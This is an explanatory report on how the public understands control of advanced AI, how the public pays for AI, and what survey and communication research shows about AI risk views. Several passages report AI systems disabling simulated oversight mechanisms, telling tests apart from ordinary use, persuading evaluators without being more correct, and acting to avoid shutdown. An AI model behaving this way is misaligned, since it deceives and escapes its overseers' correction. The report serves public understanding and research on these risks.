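# Public Understanding of Advanced AI Control and the Assurance People Require Before Funding It

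## Control, assurance and who pays for AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks associated with human thought. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text and computer code, produce images, and increasingly work as agents that plan the steps toward a user's goal and operate other software to reach it. Advanced AI means the most capable of these models and any more capable systems, including hypothetical ones that would exceed human experts. Private companies build most of it, but the public helps pay for it through taxes, bills and savings, and seldom votes on it directly. Most people who share the cost and the risk are not experts, and experts disagree about whether people will be able to control such systems.

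### What controlling an AI system means

In practice, control means being able to direct a system, correct it and stop it. Directing it means getting it to do what its operators intended, which may differ from what they typed. Correcting it means noticing that something has gone wrong and changing the system's behavior. Stopping it means shutting it down and making sure it stays off. Controllability is how well people can do these things, even when the system is very capable. It depends on the setting as well as the software. A person can close a chatbot's window, but the same model is much harder to stop once a company has let it run servers and make payments.

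Developers can fail to direct an AI model's behavior without anything dramatic happening. They train the model by rewarding results that look right, rather than writing its behavior line by line. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, describes a game-playing agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

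More ability can mean less control, because it can make work harder to check and the worker harder to replace. A shop owner hires a teenager to count the till, and if the total looks wrong, the owner counts again. Years later, the same owner hires an accountant to handle payroll, taxes and loans. An instruction such as "keep the tax bill low" leaves much to interpretation. An error could sit in the books for years because the owner cannot follow them, and the accountant knows when the auditor is due. Dismissing the accountant in the last week of the month might leave the staff unpaid. All of this can happen even if the accountant is honest.

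AI systems already show some of the same difficulties. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and that some have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in the laboratory after researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs". The comparison with the accountant has an important limit, because an accountant, unlike an AI system, has a license to lose and cannot copy himself onto another computer.

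Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They argue that this would require a system that can undermine control, a tendency to do so, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Some experts think the outcome could be as bad as human extinction. Others think loss of control is implausible, because systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch them first. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet operate alone for long enough to cause loss of control. They also reported that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such judgments soon go out of date.

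### Being safe, being shown to be safe, and being believed

People who argue about AI safety often confuse three claims: that a system is safe, that good evidence shows it is safe, and that the public believes the evidence. Similarly, the wiring in an old house may be sound even if no electrician has inspected it. An inspection provides evidence, but the evidence is poor if the inspection is careless. A buyer may trust a worthless certificate or dismiss one based on a careful inspection.

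Assurance is evidence and argument, open to checking by others, that a system meets a stated standard of safety. A developer might present it in a safety case, a structured written argument that the system is safe for a stated use. A company that calls its model safe without saying how safe, or that keeps its test results private, has given a promise rather than assurance. For AI, the evidence is also hard to gather. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, good behavior in the test is weaker evidence about ordinary use, even if the model is in fact harmless.

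Surveys of trust measure what people believe, and reveal little about whether a system is safe or how good the evidence for its safety is. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81% of people in Singapore and an average of 54% across the countries surveyed. People in both countries can use many of the same models, so the gap must come largely from what they think of their governments rather than from the technology. Similarly, an advertising campaign could raise trust in a system without making it safer or adding to the evidence that it is safe.

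### How the public pays

Taxes pay for research through university grants and publicly owned computers. Taxpayers cannot withhold the share that goes to AI and can only vote for people who would spend it differently. Government loans and loan guarantees are less visible. They cost little unless the borrower defaults, in which case taxpayers bear the loss.

Tax breaks for data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, are the best-documented way the public pays for AI, at least in the United States. Fortune (2026) explains that a data center that meets a state's minimum threshold pays no sales tax on its equipment for years after construction. Some states offer property-tax reductions or tax credits instead. Servers are expensive and wear out quickly, so the lost revenue grows fast. News From The States counts 38 states with such incentives. In Virginia, the exemption cost $1.6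 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 16 times the early annual projections, Bloomberg Government reports. Texas had expected to give up $130 million and gave up more than $1 billion. Georgia raised its estimate for fiscal 2026 by 664%, to $2.5 billion, according to findings by the research group Good Jobs First, reposted by AutoInformed.

Good Jobs First campaigns against these tax breaks, and its opponents object to calling them a "cost". The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, so data centers are treated like other businesses. Whether an exemption costs a state money depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have built elsewhere, the state would not have collected the revenue anyway. If it would have built in the state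 regardless, other taxpayers have covered the difference or gone without services. Neither side's totals establish which is the case. But the forecasts were wrong by a factor of eight in Texas and sixteen in Virginia, so neither the legislators who approved the exemptions nor their voters knew the price. At least 14 states do not report the lost revenue.

Voters have some say in this through elected bodies, and they have begun to use it. Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) reports that more than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting their data center tax exemptions by March 2026, and describes residents complaining to county commissioners in Coweta County, Georgia. Virginia's legislature ended its regular 2026 session without a budget because of a dispute over the state's exemption. Maine lawmakers approved a temporary ban on data centers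 larger than 20 megawatts and sent it to the governor, according to Stateline's *Several States Didn’t Report Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks, Study Says* (2026).

Households have less choice about paying for AI through their electricity bills. When a utility builds lines and power plants to serve data centers, regulators decide how to divide the cost between the new customers and everyone else, and a household can reduce its share only by using less power. Residents have more say over land, because local boards usually rule on zoning and hold hearings, though the neighbors of a site have to live with the decision. Some people choose to put their savings into AI companies by buying shares, but many more own such shares through a pension or an index fund, which buys a slice of the whole stock market, and they may not know it.

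### How to read a survey

Few of these routes involve asking people what they want, so pollsters ask them instead, about data centers among other things. Polls vary enormously in quality, and the first thing to check is how the pollster found the respondents. In a probability-based sample, the pollster picks people at random, typically from a list of nearly all home addresses. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, often for a small reward. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared answers to the same 2021 questionnaire from three samples of each type, 29,937 adults in all, with 28 facts known from government data. The probability-based samples were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error was about 11 points. But all three probability-based panels overstated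 voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, which suggests that civically active people are more likely to join them.

Some respondents in opt-in samples click through surveys for the money. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put trap questions to 11,114 people. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one of four traps. Such respondents can greatly inflate estimates of rare opinions. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, recalls an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the question to its randomly recruited panel and got 3%. Outside the United States, the problem may be that some people are not online at all. Stanford HAI notes that in one global survey of AI at work, the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately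 urban and educated.

The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, it is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 people and an even split, that comes to about 3 points either way. The margin on the gap between two answers is roughly double, so a lead of 52% to 48% in such a poll may be nothing. Subgroups have wider margins still. And the formula assumes random selection, which is why the American Association for Public Opinion Research, as Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes it, calls a margin of sampling error on an opt-in sample misleading. Pollsters print one anyway. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* gives a margin of 2.1% for 3,969 likely voters reached over web panels. If those panels were opt-in, as web panels commonly are, the figure conveys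 a precision that the method cannot deliver.

The wording of a question can change a poll's result more than sampling does. Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster gives them (acquiescence bias). MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* asked for agreement that "industry should invest more in AI assurance measures to protect the public". This statement mentions a benefit but no cost, and many respondents could not define "assurance". Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recommends asking respondents to choose between stated alternatives instead. It also gives an example of how mentioning a downside can reduce support. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that thousands of US troops might become casualties. Polls that ask whether AI should be safer without mentioning the cost or delay may overstate support in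 the same way.

Forced choices can mislead as well. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a think tank's attack on a poll by Blue Rose Research, quotes an item that asked people to choose between helping workers at the expense of tech companies' profits and giving incentives to tech companies that might profit while eliminating jobs. The item offered no option that was good for both. The criticism is fair, but ITIF has its own bias. It would rather have led with the near-even split between optimists and pessimists about AI's future than with the 69% who expected a superintelligent AI to be mostly harmful. These results answer different questions, so neither refutes the other.

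Blue Rose was testing which messages win support for Democrats, and the AI Policy Institute has a sister organization that lobbies on AI. Sponsors usually influence findings by choosing the questions and deciding which results to publicize. Displaying a sponsor's name seems to matter little. In *Should we worry about sponsorship-induced bias in online political science surveys?*, Leeper and Thorson (2020) compared a university with a marketing firm and found no effect on the quality of responses. The best protection is to check whether a finding holds across different sponsors and wordings. Roser compared five probability-based American surveys. In Pew's, which offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In Quinnipiac's, 55% chose more harm than good and 34% chose more good than harm. The percentages depend on the question,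 but negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five surveys.

### What would be enough, and who decides

We may know that people are worried about advanced AI without knowing what evidence of control would reassure them, whether it should, or who decides if it is enough. The evidence needed may also vary from person to person. An engineer may want to see how a system behaves under attack, while an investor can accept the risk of losing money and a neighbor of the data center cannot leave as easily as the investor can sell. The people who currently decide often act for others, such as legislators for taxpayers or pension trustees for savers, and few of them are equipped to examine an AI model. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 open letter, calls for a prohibition on developing AI far beyond human ability until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and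 controllably, and strong public buy-in. It does not specify how to measure either.

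## What non-specialists know about AI capabilities and control

Most Americans know that chatbots write text and sometimes get facts wrong. Fewer know that AI systems can deceive people or act to avoid a shutdown. These abilities matter most for control, because operators will struggle to correct a system whose reports they cannot believe or to stop one that resists shutdown.

### A quiz on what AI can already do

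*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, reports a survey that compared people's opinions of advanced AI with their knowledge of current AI. The institute works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies and favors strong oversight of AI. The research firm Bryson Gillette ran the survey and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm questioned 2,000 US adults online from September 29 to October 5, 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. It says it selected all of them at random but doesn't say from what list. If the panel's members had volunteered to join it, the stated margin of error of 2.2 points is too small.

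Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which would match skilled humans across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best of them. In both descriptions, they read that supporters expect benefits and critics warn of risks. They then rated reasons for and against developing each kind of system.

For each of the 16 abilities in the knowledge quiz, respondents chose whether AI already had it, would gain it within a stated number of years, or never would. They could also answer "not sure". Bryson Gillette put people with 12 or more right answers in a high-knowledge group (24% of adults), those with 8 to 11 in a moderate group (61%) and the rest in a low group (15%). Many people recognized that AI can translate correctly and recommend films, and that it cannot feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half correctly judged its ability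 to deceive humans. Fewer knew that it can take action to prevent its own shutdown.

Bryson Gillette does not explain who decided the right answers, or on what evidence. AI can clearly recommend films, but the answers on deception and shutdown depend on what "can" means. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled oversight in a laboratory, while someone who answered "not yet" may have been thinking of the chatbot on her phone. There is no agreed test for emotions in a machine, so the official answer on that question is closer to a common opinion than a measurement.

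The answers can also go out of date, but only those that say AI "cannot yet" do something, since it may gain the ability at any time. Of the answers Bryson Gillette discusses, the one about running a company most needs checking before anyone reuses the quiz, because AI agents would have to do that work and they are improving quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) follows a benchmark that rates AI models by how long their tasks would take a human expert. In April 2026 the best model could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success, and by May 8 the figure was just over three hours.

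Guessing makes the moderate group hard to interpret. If the scorers counted each answer only as "AI can do this now" or "it cannot yet", someone who tossed a coin for every item would average 8 right answers out of 16. They would land in the moderate group 56% of the time and the high group only about 4% of the time, so a high score is stronger evidence of knowledge than a moderate one.

### How people think chatbots work

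Beliefs about how AI works affect how easy it seems to control. Developers train chatbots instead of writing rules for them, so there is often no rule to change when a chatbot behaves badly. Someone who thinks programmers write the rules would expect them to fix bad behavior by changing one.

The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults in August 2025. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an academic's reanalysis of their data, reports that 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but only 39% knew that they learn by reading huge amounts of text. A third of respondents thought programmers had written down rules for how to write. Asked what a chatbot does with a question, 28% correctly answered that it guesses which words should come next, while 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Regular users did no better, with 27% right and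 44% choosing the database. The database answer has some basis, since some chatbots search the web before they reply, but they still compose the reply word by word and can get it wrong.

People seem to know more about chatbots' errors than about the reasons for them. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports a web survey of 2,519 US adults from October 2025. About 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 53% had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Only 47% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", meaning make things up. The Searchlight poll tested the word itself and found that only 51% knew what it meant, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Polls that test vocabulary can therefore make people look more naive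 than they are.

In Wisconsin, about 42% of respondents agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text or images, "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33% disagreed and the rest took neither side. The statement is ambiguous, because respondents might count the developers' training as telling the system what to do, and agree-or-disagree questions attract some automatic agreement. Only 22% thought these systems could make the right decisions without human supervision. Many people seem to think of AI as a tool that may malfunction but will not disobey. That would fit with Pew Research Center (2026), which found that chatbots were the most common thing to come to mind first when Americans think of AI, while about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

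### Which failures people notice

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether people would spot a problem in an ordinary situation, which a quiz cannot show. They gave 960 people in the United States short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. They adapted many of the scenarios from published reports of real incidents, and eight specialists checked what kind of failure each one illustrated. In one scenario, a cook asks for nut-free recipes and gets one containing a cereal with nuts. In another, someone asks about a dog with diarrhea and Waso recommends euthanasia.

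Each participant read one of 24 scenarios. About half read only the beginning and described what might go wrong. The others also read about the failure and judged how likely something similar was in real life. Of the answers from participants who had to imagine a failure, 27% mentioned made-up information and 28% mentioned output that was poor in some other way. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, improper data collection, or developers not disclosing what a model cannot do. Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the failures they encounter when using AI themselves. Non-users mentioned improper data collection more often than users did, perhaps because it was a reason they avoided AI.

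Some of this pattern comes from the study's design. Most scenarios made the participant the chatbot's user, and people may not readily imagine themselves doing something wrong. People can also find a problem plausible when someone describes it, even if they didn't think of it themselves. Participants rated failures that come from how people use AI among the most likely. Everyone who read about students having AI write their essays called it very likely, but only one person said the same about a chatbot that answered in gibberish.

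The harms people foresaw depended more on the setting than on the type of failure. Li and colleagues classed both the nut recipe and a trivia scenario in which Waso overlooks Kenya as failures of common sense. Participants worried about injury from the recipe and about the trivia answer spreading false beliefs. A person who has learned to double-check trivia may therefore not recognize the same weakness elsewhere.

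Li and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 93% of the participants used generative AI. The researchers do not claim that their sample is nationally representative. None of the scenarios involved a system that resists its operators' attempts to stop it, so the study covers everyday faults rather than loss of control.

### How many people use AI

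Estimates of AI use vary with the question asked. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each, drawn from a probability-based panel. In June and July 2026, 76% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and 79% had used or interacted with it in the past month. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March about particular activities, such as research and writing, and 27% said they had never used AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier. Pew asked about chatbots, and 49% said they used them, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

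More people have tried AI, but they are not necessarily using it more. In Annenberg's surveys, the share using it almost every day fell from 22% in February and March to 16% in the summer, while the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Both changes are larger than sampling error would usually produce. They may be partly seasonal, since students use AI less when school is out.

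### Where experts and the public differ

Experts and the public disagree more about AI's benefits than about its harms. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and compared their answers with surveys of the British public from 2023. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of researchers. Yet both groups picked the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough, because the researchers worked in 92 countries and fewer than one in ten of those invited replied. When asked for their single biggest worry, about 4% of the researchers named keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control. That figure leaves out researchers who worry about control but worry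 more about something else.

Stanford HAI reports that in the United States, 73% of AI experts expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. Only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected it to improve elections.

Recent surveys also suggest that the public underestimates how fast AI is improving. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and members of the public when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037. For the end of 2026, the public's median forecast was three-hour tasks, only slightly below the experts' 3.4 hours. A model passed the three-hour mark while the survey was still open.

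Older surveys, by contrast, found that the public expected advanced AI soon. Zhang (2019) reported that Americans put the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" within ten years at 54%. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the same report, cites a study in which the median non-expert gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2039, while the median expert gave the same chance by 2061. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, about half of Americans expected expert-level AI within two years. People may give early dates for a broad milestone and late ones for a specific test, so it is too simple to say that the public expects slow progress in AI.

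### Does opposition come from ignorance?

Scientists and policymakers have often blamed mistrust of a new technology on ignorance. O'Donovan and colleagues consider this explanation flawed, but it has some support in the case of AI. Experts are more optimistic about AI than the public is, and heavy users are more optimistic than non-users. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. But people who dislike AI also avoid it, which would produce the same gap. On some subjects, the two groups barely differed. 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users opposed new data centers nearby, and similar shares of both groups expected harm to privacy.

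Bryson Gillette found that people who scored well on the quiz were more worried, as the percentages below show. This suggests that ignorance did not cause the fear.

| View | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79 | 65 | 48 |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 77 | 66 | 52 |
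| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91 | 83 | 68 |

Among high scorers, 71% opposed building expert-level AI under current conditions, compared with 45% of low scorers. High scorers were the most enthusiastic about cures, so they were not simply hostile to the technology.

These figures are evidence against the idea that opponents have not heard what AI can do, but the quiz probably exaggerates the pattern. Respondents earned two points for believing that AI can already deceive people and resist shutdown, and both beliefs are reasons to be afraid. If the quiz had asked only about medical uses, high scores might have been linked with hope instead. Careless respondents could also widen the gap, because people who click at random tend to get low scores and express weak opinions on both sides, as the low-scoring group did. That group was also younger than average,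 and opt-in surveys are least accurate for young adults.

### Knowing about AI and feeling expert

People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert resembled the low scorers in some ways. Forty-six percent of them supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, as did 39% of low scorers. A quarter of them thought something would prevent expert-level AI from being developed, compared with 26% of low scorers and only 8% of high scorers. Most high scorers (80%) described their own knowledge as basic or working.

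Self-rated and tested knowledge of AI can diverge because people may judge their knowledge by their experience or by comparison with others. A person who uses AI every day may feel expert without having read about the tests in which models deceived people. A worried reader of AI news may know about those tests but still call her knowledge basic because she is comparing herself with engineers. In April 2025, 47% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2025) that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, while 28% of respondents in the Searchlight poll could identify what a chatbot does with a question.

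Earlier studies had similar findings. Li and colleagues cite one in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while those who had used it tended to see its benefits. Zhang found more support for high-level machine intelligence among people with technical experience.

Self-rated experts may have other reasons for their views. Some work in technology and stand to gain from it. Some really are experts, and a 16-item quiz written for the public cannot identify them. Others may agree with any statement in a survey, including that they are experts. Among respondents who reported working in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

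Researchers could not learn from even a perfect quiz how teaching people about AI would change their opinions. High scorers were richer and more often college-educated than low scorers, and nearly half of them were 55 or older. Any of these differences might explain their caution. Their worry may also have come before their knowledge, since people who are anxious about AI have more reason to read about it. Teaching a low scorer that AI can deceive people would raise her score by a point without changing her age, income or reading habits. To find out how an explanation affects opinions, researchers have to give it to some people, chosen at random, and not to others.

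## How explanations of AI risk and control change what people think

An explanation of a risk succeeds if people understand the risk, whatever they then decide, while persuasion succeeds only if they agree. A doctor explains a risk when she tells a patient that three in a hundred people get an infection after an operation. If she instead describes one patient who nearly died of it, hoping to sway his decision, she is persuading him. Researchers can test an explanation by asking people factual questions afterward, but in the main experiments on messages about AI they asked for opinions instead. Opinions are not a measure of understanding, because people can change their minds without understanding more and can learn a lot without changing their minds.

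### The deficit model

Critics of the idea that ignorance causes mistrust of technology call it the deficit model, and they often blame it on Bodmer's *The public understanding of science* (1985). The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, endorsed that report, which led to a large expansion of science communication. Nerlich (2017) recalls the report being widely blamed, but asks who actually held the view, and on what evidence.

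People who know more about science like it slightly more, as the deficit model predicts. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, analyzed a survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries and found this pattern everywhere except Morocco. After they allowed for income, education and other differences, the link was 0.16 on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, so knowledge accounts for only 2% or 3% of the variation in attitudes. A 2008 analysis of earlier surveys produced almost the same figure. The 2024 study's measure of knowledge was crude, since one of its three questions was whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine.

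On contested subjects, the link between knowledge and favourable views can disappear or reverse. Sturgis and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about the science of biofuels saw greater risks in them. In other studies, knowledge made no difference to the views of religious or conservative people, or made their views more negative. In the AI quiz, too, the best-informed people were the most worried.

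Scientists still tend to act as if the deficit model were true. *Scientists' deficit perception of the public impedes their behavioral intentions* cites research by Dudo and Besley in which scientists' main goals in dealing with the public were to inform people and defend science from misinformation, while building trust was among their lowest priorities.

Both sides of the AI debate use the deficit model, expecting that people who understood AI better would come round to their view. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, argue that a lack of education about AI is one of the main reasons people fear existential risk, meaning human extinction or something similarly permanent. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to demand more regulation, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people are too calm, partly because they underestimate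 exponential growth. Neither group tested its assumption by teaching people about AI and then asking what they thought.

### Finding out what people already believe

The mental models method starts from what people already believe rather than what they don't know. Morgan, Fischhoff, Bostrom and Atman set it out in *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002). Researchers first draw a diagram of what experts think causes a hazard and what reduces it. They then interview a small number of laypeople, using open questions to draw out their own ideas, and compare the answers with the diagram. Next, they use a questionnaire to measure how common each belief is in a larger group. Finally, they write an explanation that focuses on the gaps that could change someone's decision, and test drafts on readers.

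An early application concerned radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Some people thought that radon contaminated a house permanently, as nuclear waste might. People who believe this have little reason to test for radon, because they think no repair would help. Correcting that belief is therefore more useful than explaining the chemistry of the gas at length.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. In one chain, people come to depend on AI, lose the incentive to learn critical skills, and end up unable to maintain civilization. Setting out the steps makes it easier to see where two people disagree. For example, one may doubt that people will stop learning the skills, and the other may think people could relearn them.

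Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* collected laypeople's beliefs in their own words. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The group then asked 1,101 new respondents for their reasons and sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

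The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other problems mattered more. Many of these respondents named climate change. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. About 9% thought people would control AI, often because they believed it can only do what someone programs it to do. One respondent said they did not understand why the computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

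The beliefs about control are less common but matter more to funding decisions. Someone who thinks AI can only follow its program has no reason to pay for tests of whether it will shut down. Those who answered "not yet" may be right about today's systems, but many of them left out how long it would take to prepare for later ones.

Some respondents thought it was absurd to put AI on a level with nuclear war but still wanted someone to monitor it. Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but it did not test this experimentally. The reasons people gave may also be rationalizations. The respondents who disagreed were young, with a median age of 30, and came from Prolific, a paid survey site.

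### Two-way dialogue

A person may rank climate change above AI without misunderstanding either, so more facts about AI may not change her mind. This is one argument for dialogue, in which experts listen as well as talk. In Britain, the turning point was the House of Lords report *Science and Society* (2000). According to an article on Social Science Space, the writer Broks mocked the earlier approach as "shout louder", comparing it to an English tourist in a Spanish bar who speaks no Spanish. The Royal Society's *Science for society* (2026), a follow-up to the Bodmer report, describes a dramatic shift toward two-way engagement since 1985 but finds that many old problems remain.

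Dialogue can change which questions people ask as well as the answers they reach. An engineer might prepare a talk on how often a model obeys a shutdown command, while residents near a data center might want to know who has the authority to give that command at three in the morning. But dialogue reaches few people at a time, and organizers can also use it to persuade participants, since they choose the experts and the agenda.

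### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Experts often worry that people will trust them less if they admit to doubts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, participants read a statement about UK unemployment, tigers or global temperature. One group saw only a number, such as the official figure of 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for unemployment. A third group read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

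Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. If we picked at random one person who saw the plain figure and one who saw the range, the first would trust the figure more about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. If the second person had seen the vague sentence instead, that would rise to about 65%. The range barely affected trust in the people who produced the figure (0.03), while the vague sentence reduced it by 0.21.

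Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the *BBC News* website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Some saw a rate of 3.9% and others saw the same rate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) report similar results from 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. They told 10,519 people that about 17% of those aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, whether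 the figure described last week's deaths or forecast next week's made no difference to trust.

If people trust a figure slightly less after an explanation, the explanation may have worked, because someone who learns that a figure of 17% could be 34% should rely on it a little less.

These studies are only partly relevant to AI, because nobody has a record of past losses of control from which to calculate a range. Much of the uncertainty about AI comes from gaps in knowledge or disagreement among experts, which the review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* treats as separate from numerical error. In one study the review describes, college students read news articles about cancer research and rated the scientist as more trustworthy when the scientist pointed out the limits of the work.

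Disagreement between experts may do more damage to trust. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants trusted a scientist 0.39 standard deviations less when the person who disagreed was an expert on the same subject rather than an unrelated one. Only participants with greater scientific literacy reacted this way. If AI works similarly, a researcher who mentions that other AI experts disagree may lose some trust, mostly among scientifically literate listeners. That would not justify omitting the disagreement, because listeners need to know about it to judge the researcher's claims.

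### Catastrophes and everyday harms

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, 1,063 Americans saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in all demographic groups, but the paper reports that it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

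This method can only rank the 18 messages against one another, so it can't show how much any of them worried people or changed their minds. The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they did not measure whether anyone did. In their focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw the problem as political and thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme was also judged on only three messages, and one unpopular message about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

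Trippenbach and colleagues openly aim to mobilize people, hoping that everyday worries will create demand for policies that reduce AI's risks in general. That may be good campaigning, but signing a petition about jobs doesn't teach a person whether people can control advanced AI, and the signer may not want to pay for research to find out.

Other critics worry about the opposite, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about the existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ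 in content but not tone.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which people thought were more likely than a catastrophe. The only hint that the headlines distracted people from these harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. There was no such effect in the third experiment, which was larger.

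This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make individuals care less about present harms. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't settle whether the subject distracts institutions. A person can rate two risks highly, but a government can't spend the same research grant on both.

### What a warning changes

Describing AI in human-like terms, such as "the model thinks", made little or no difference to most of readers' opinions in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), at least after one reading. Participants read seven or eight pages of articles about AI, with or without such language. People who write about AI often worry that these phrases mislead readers.

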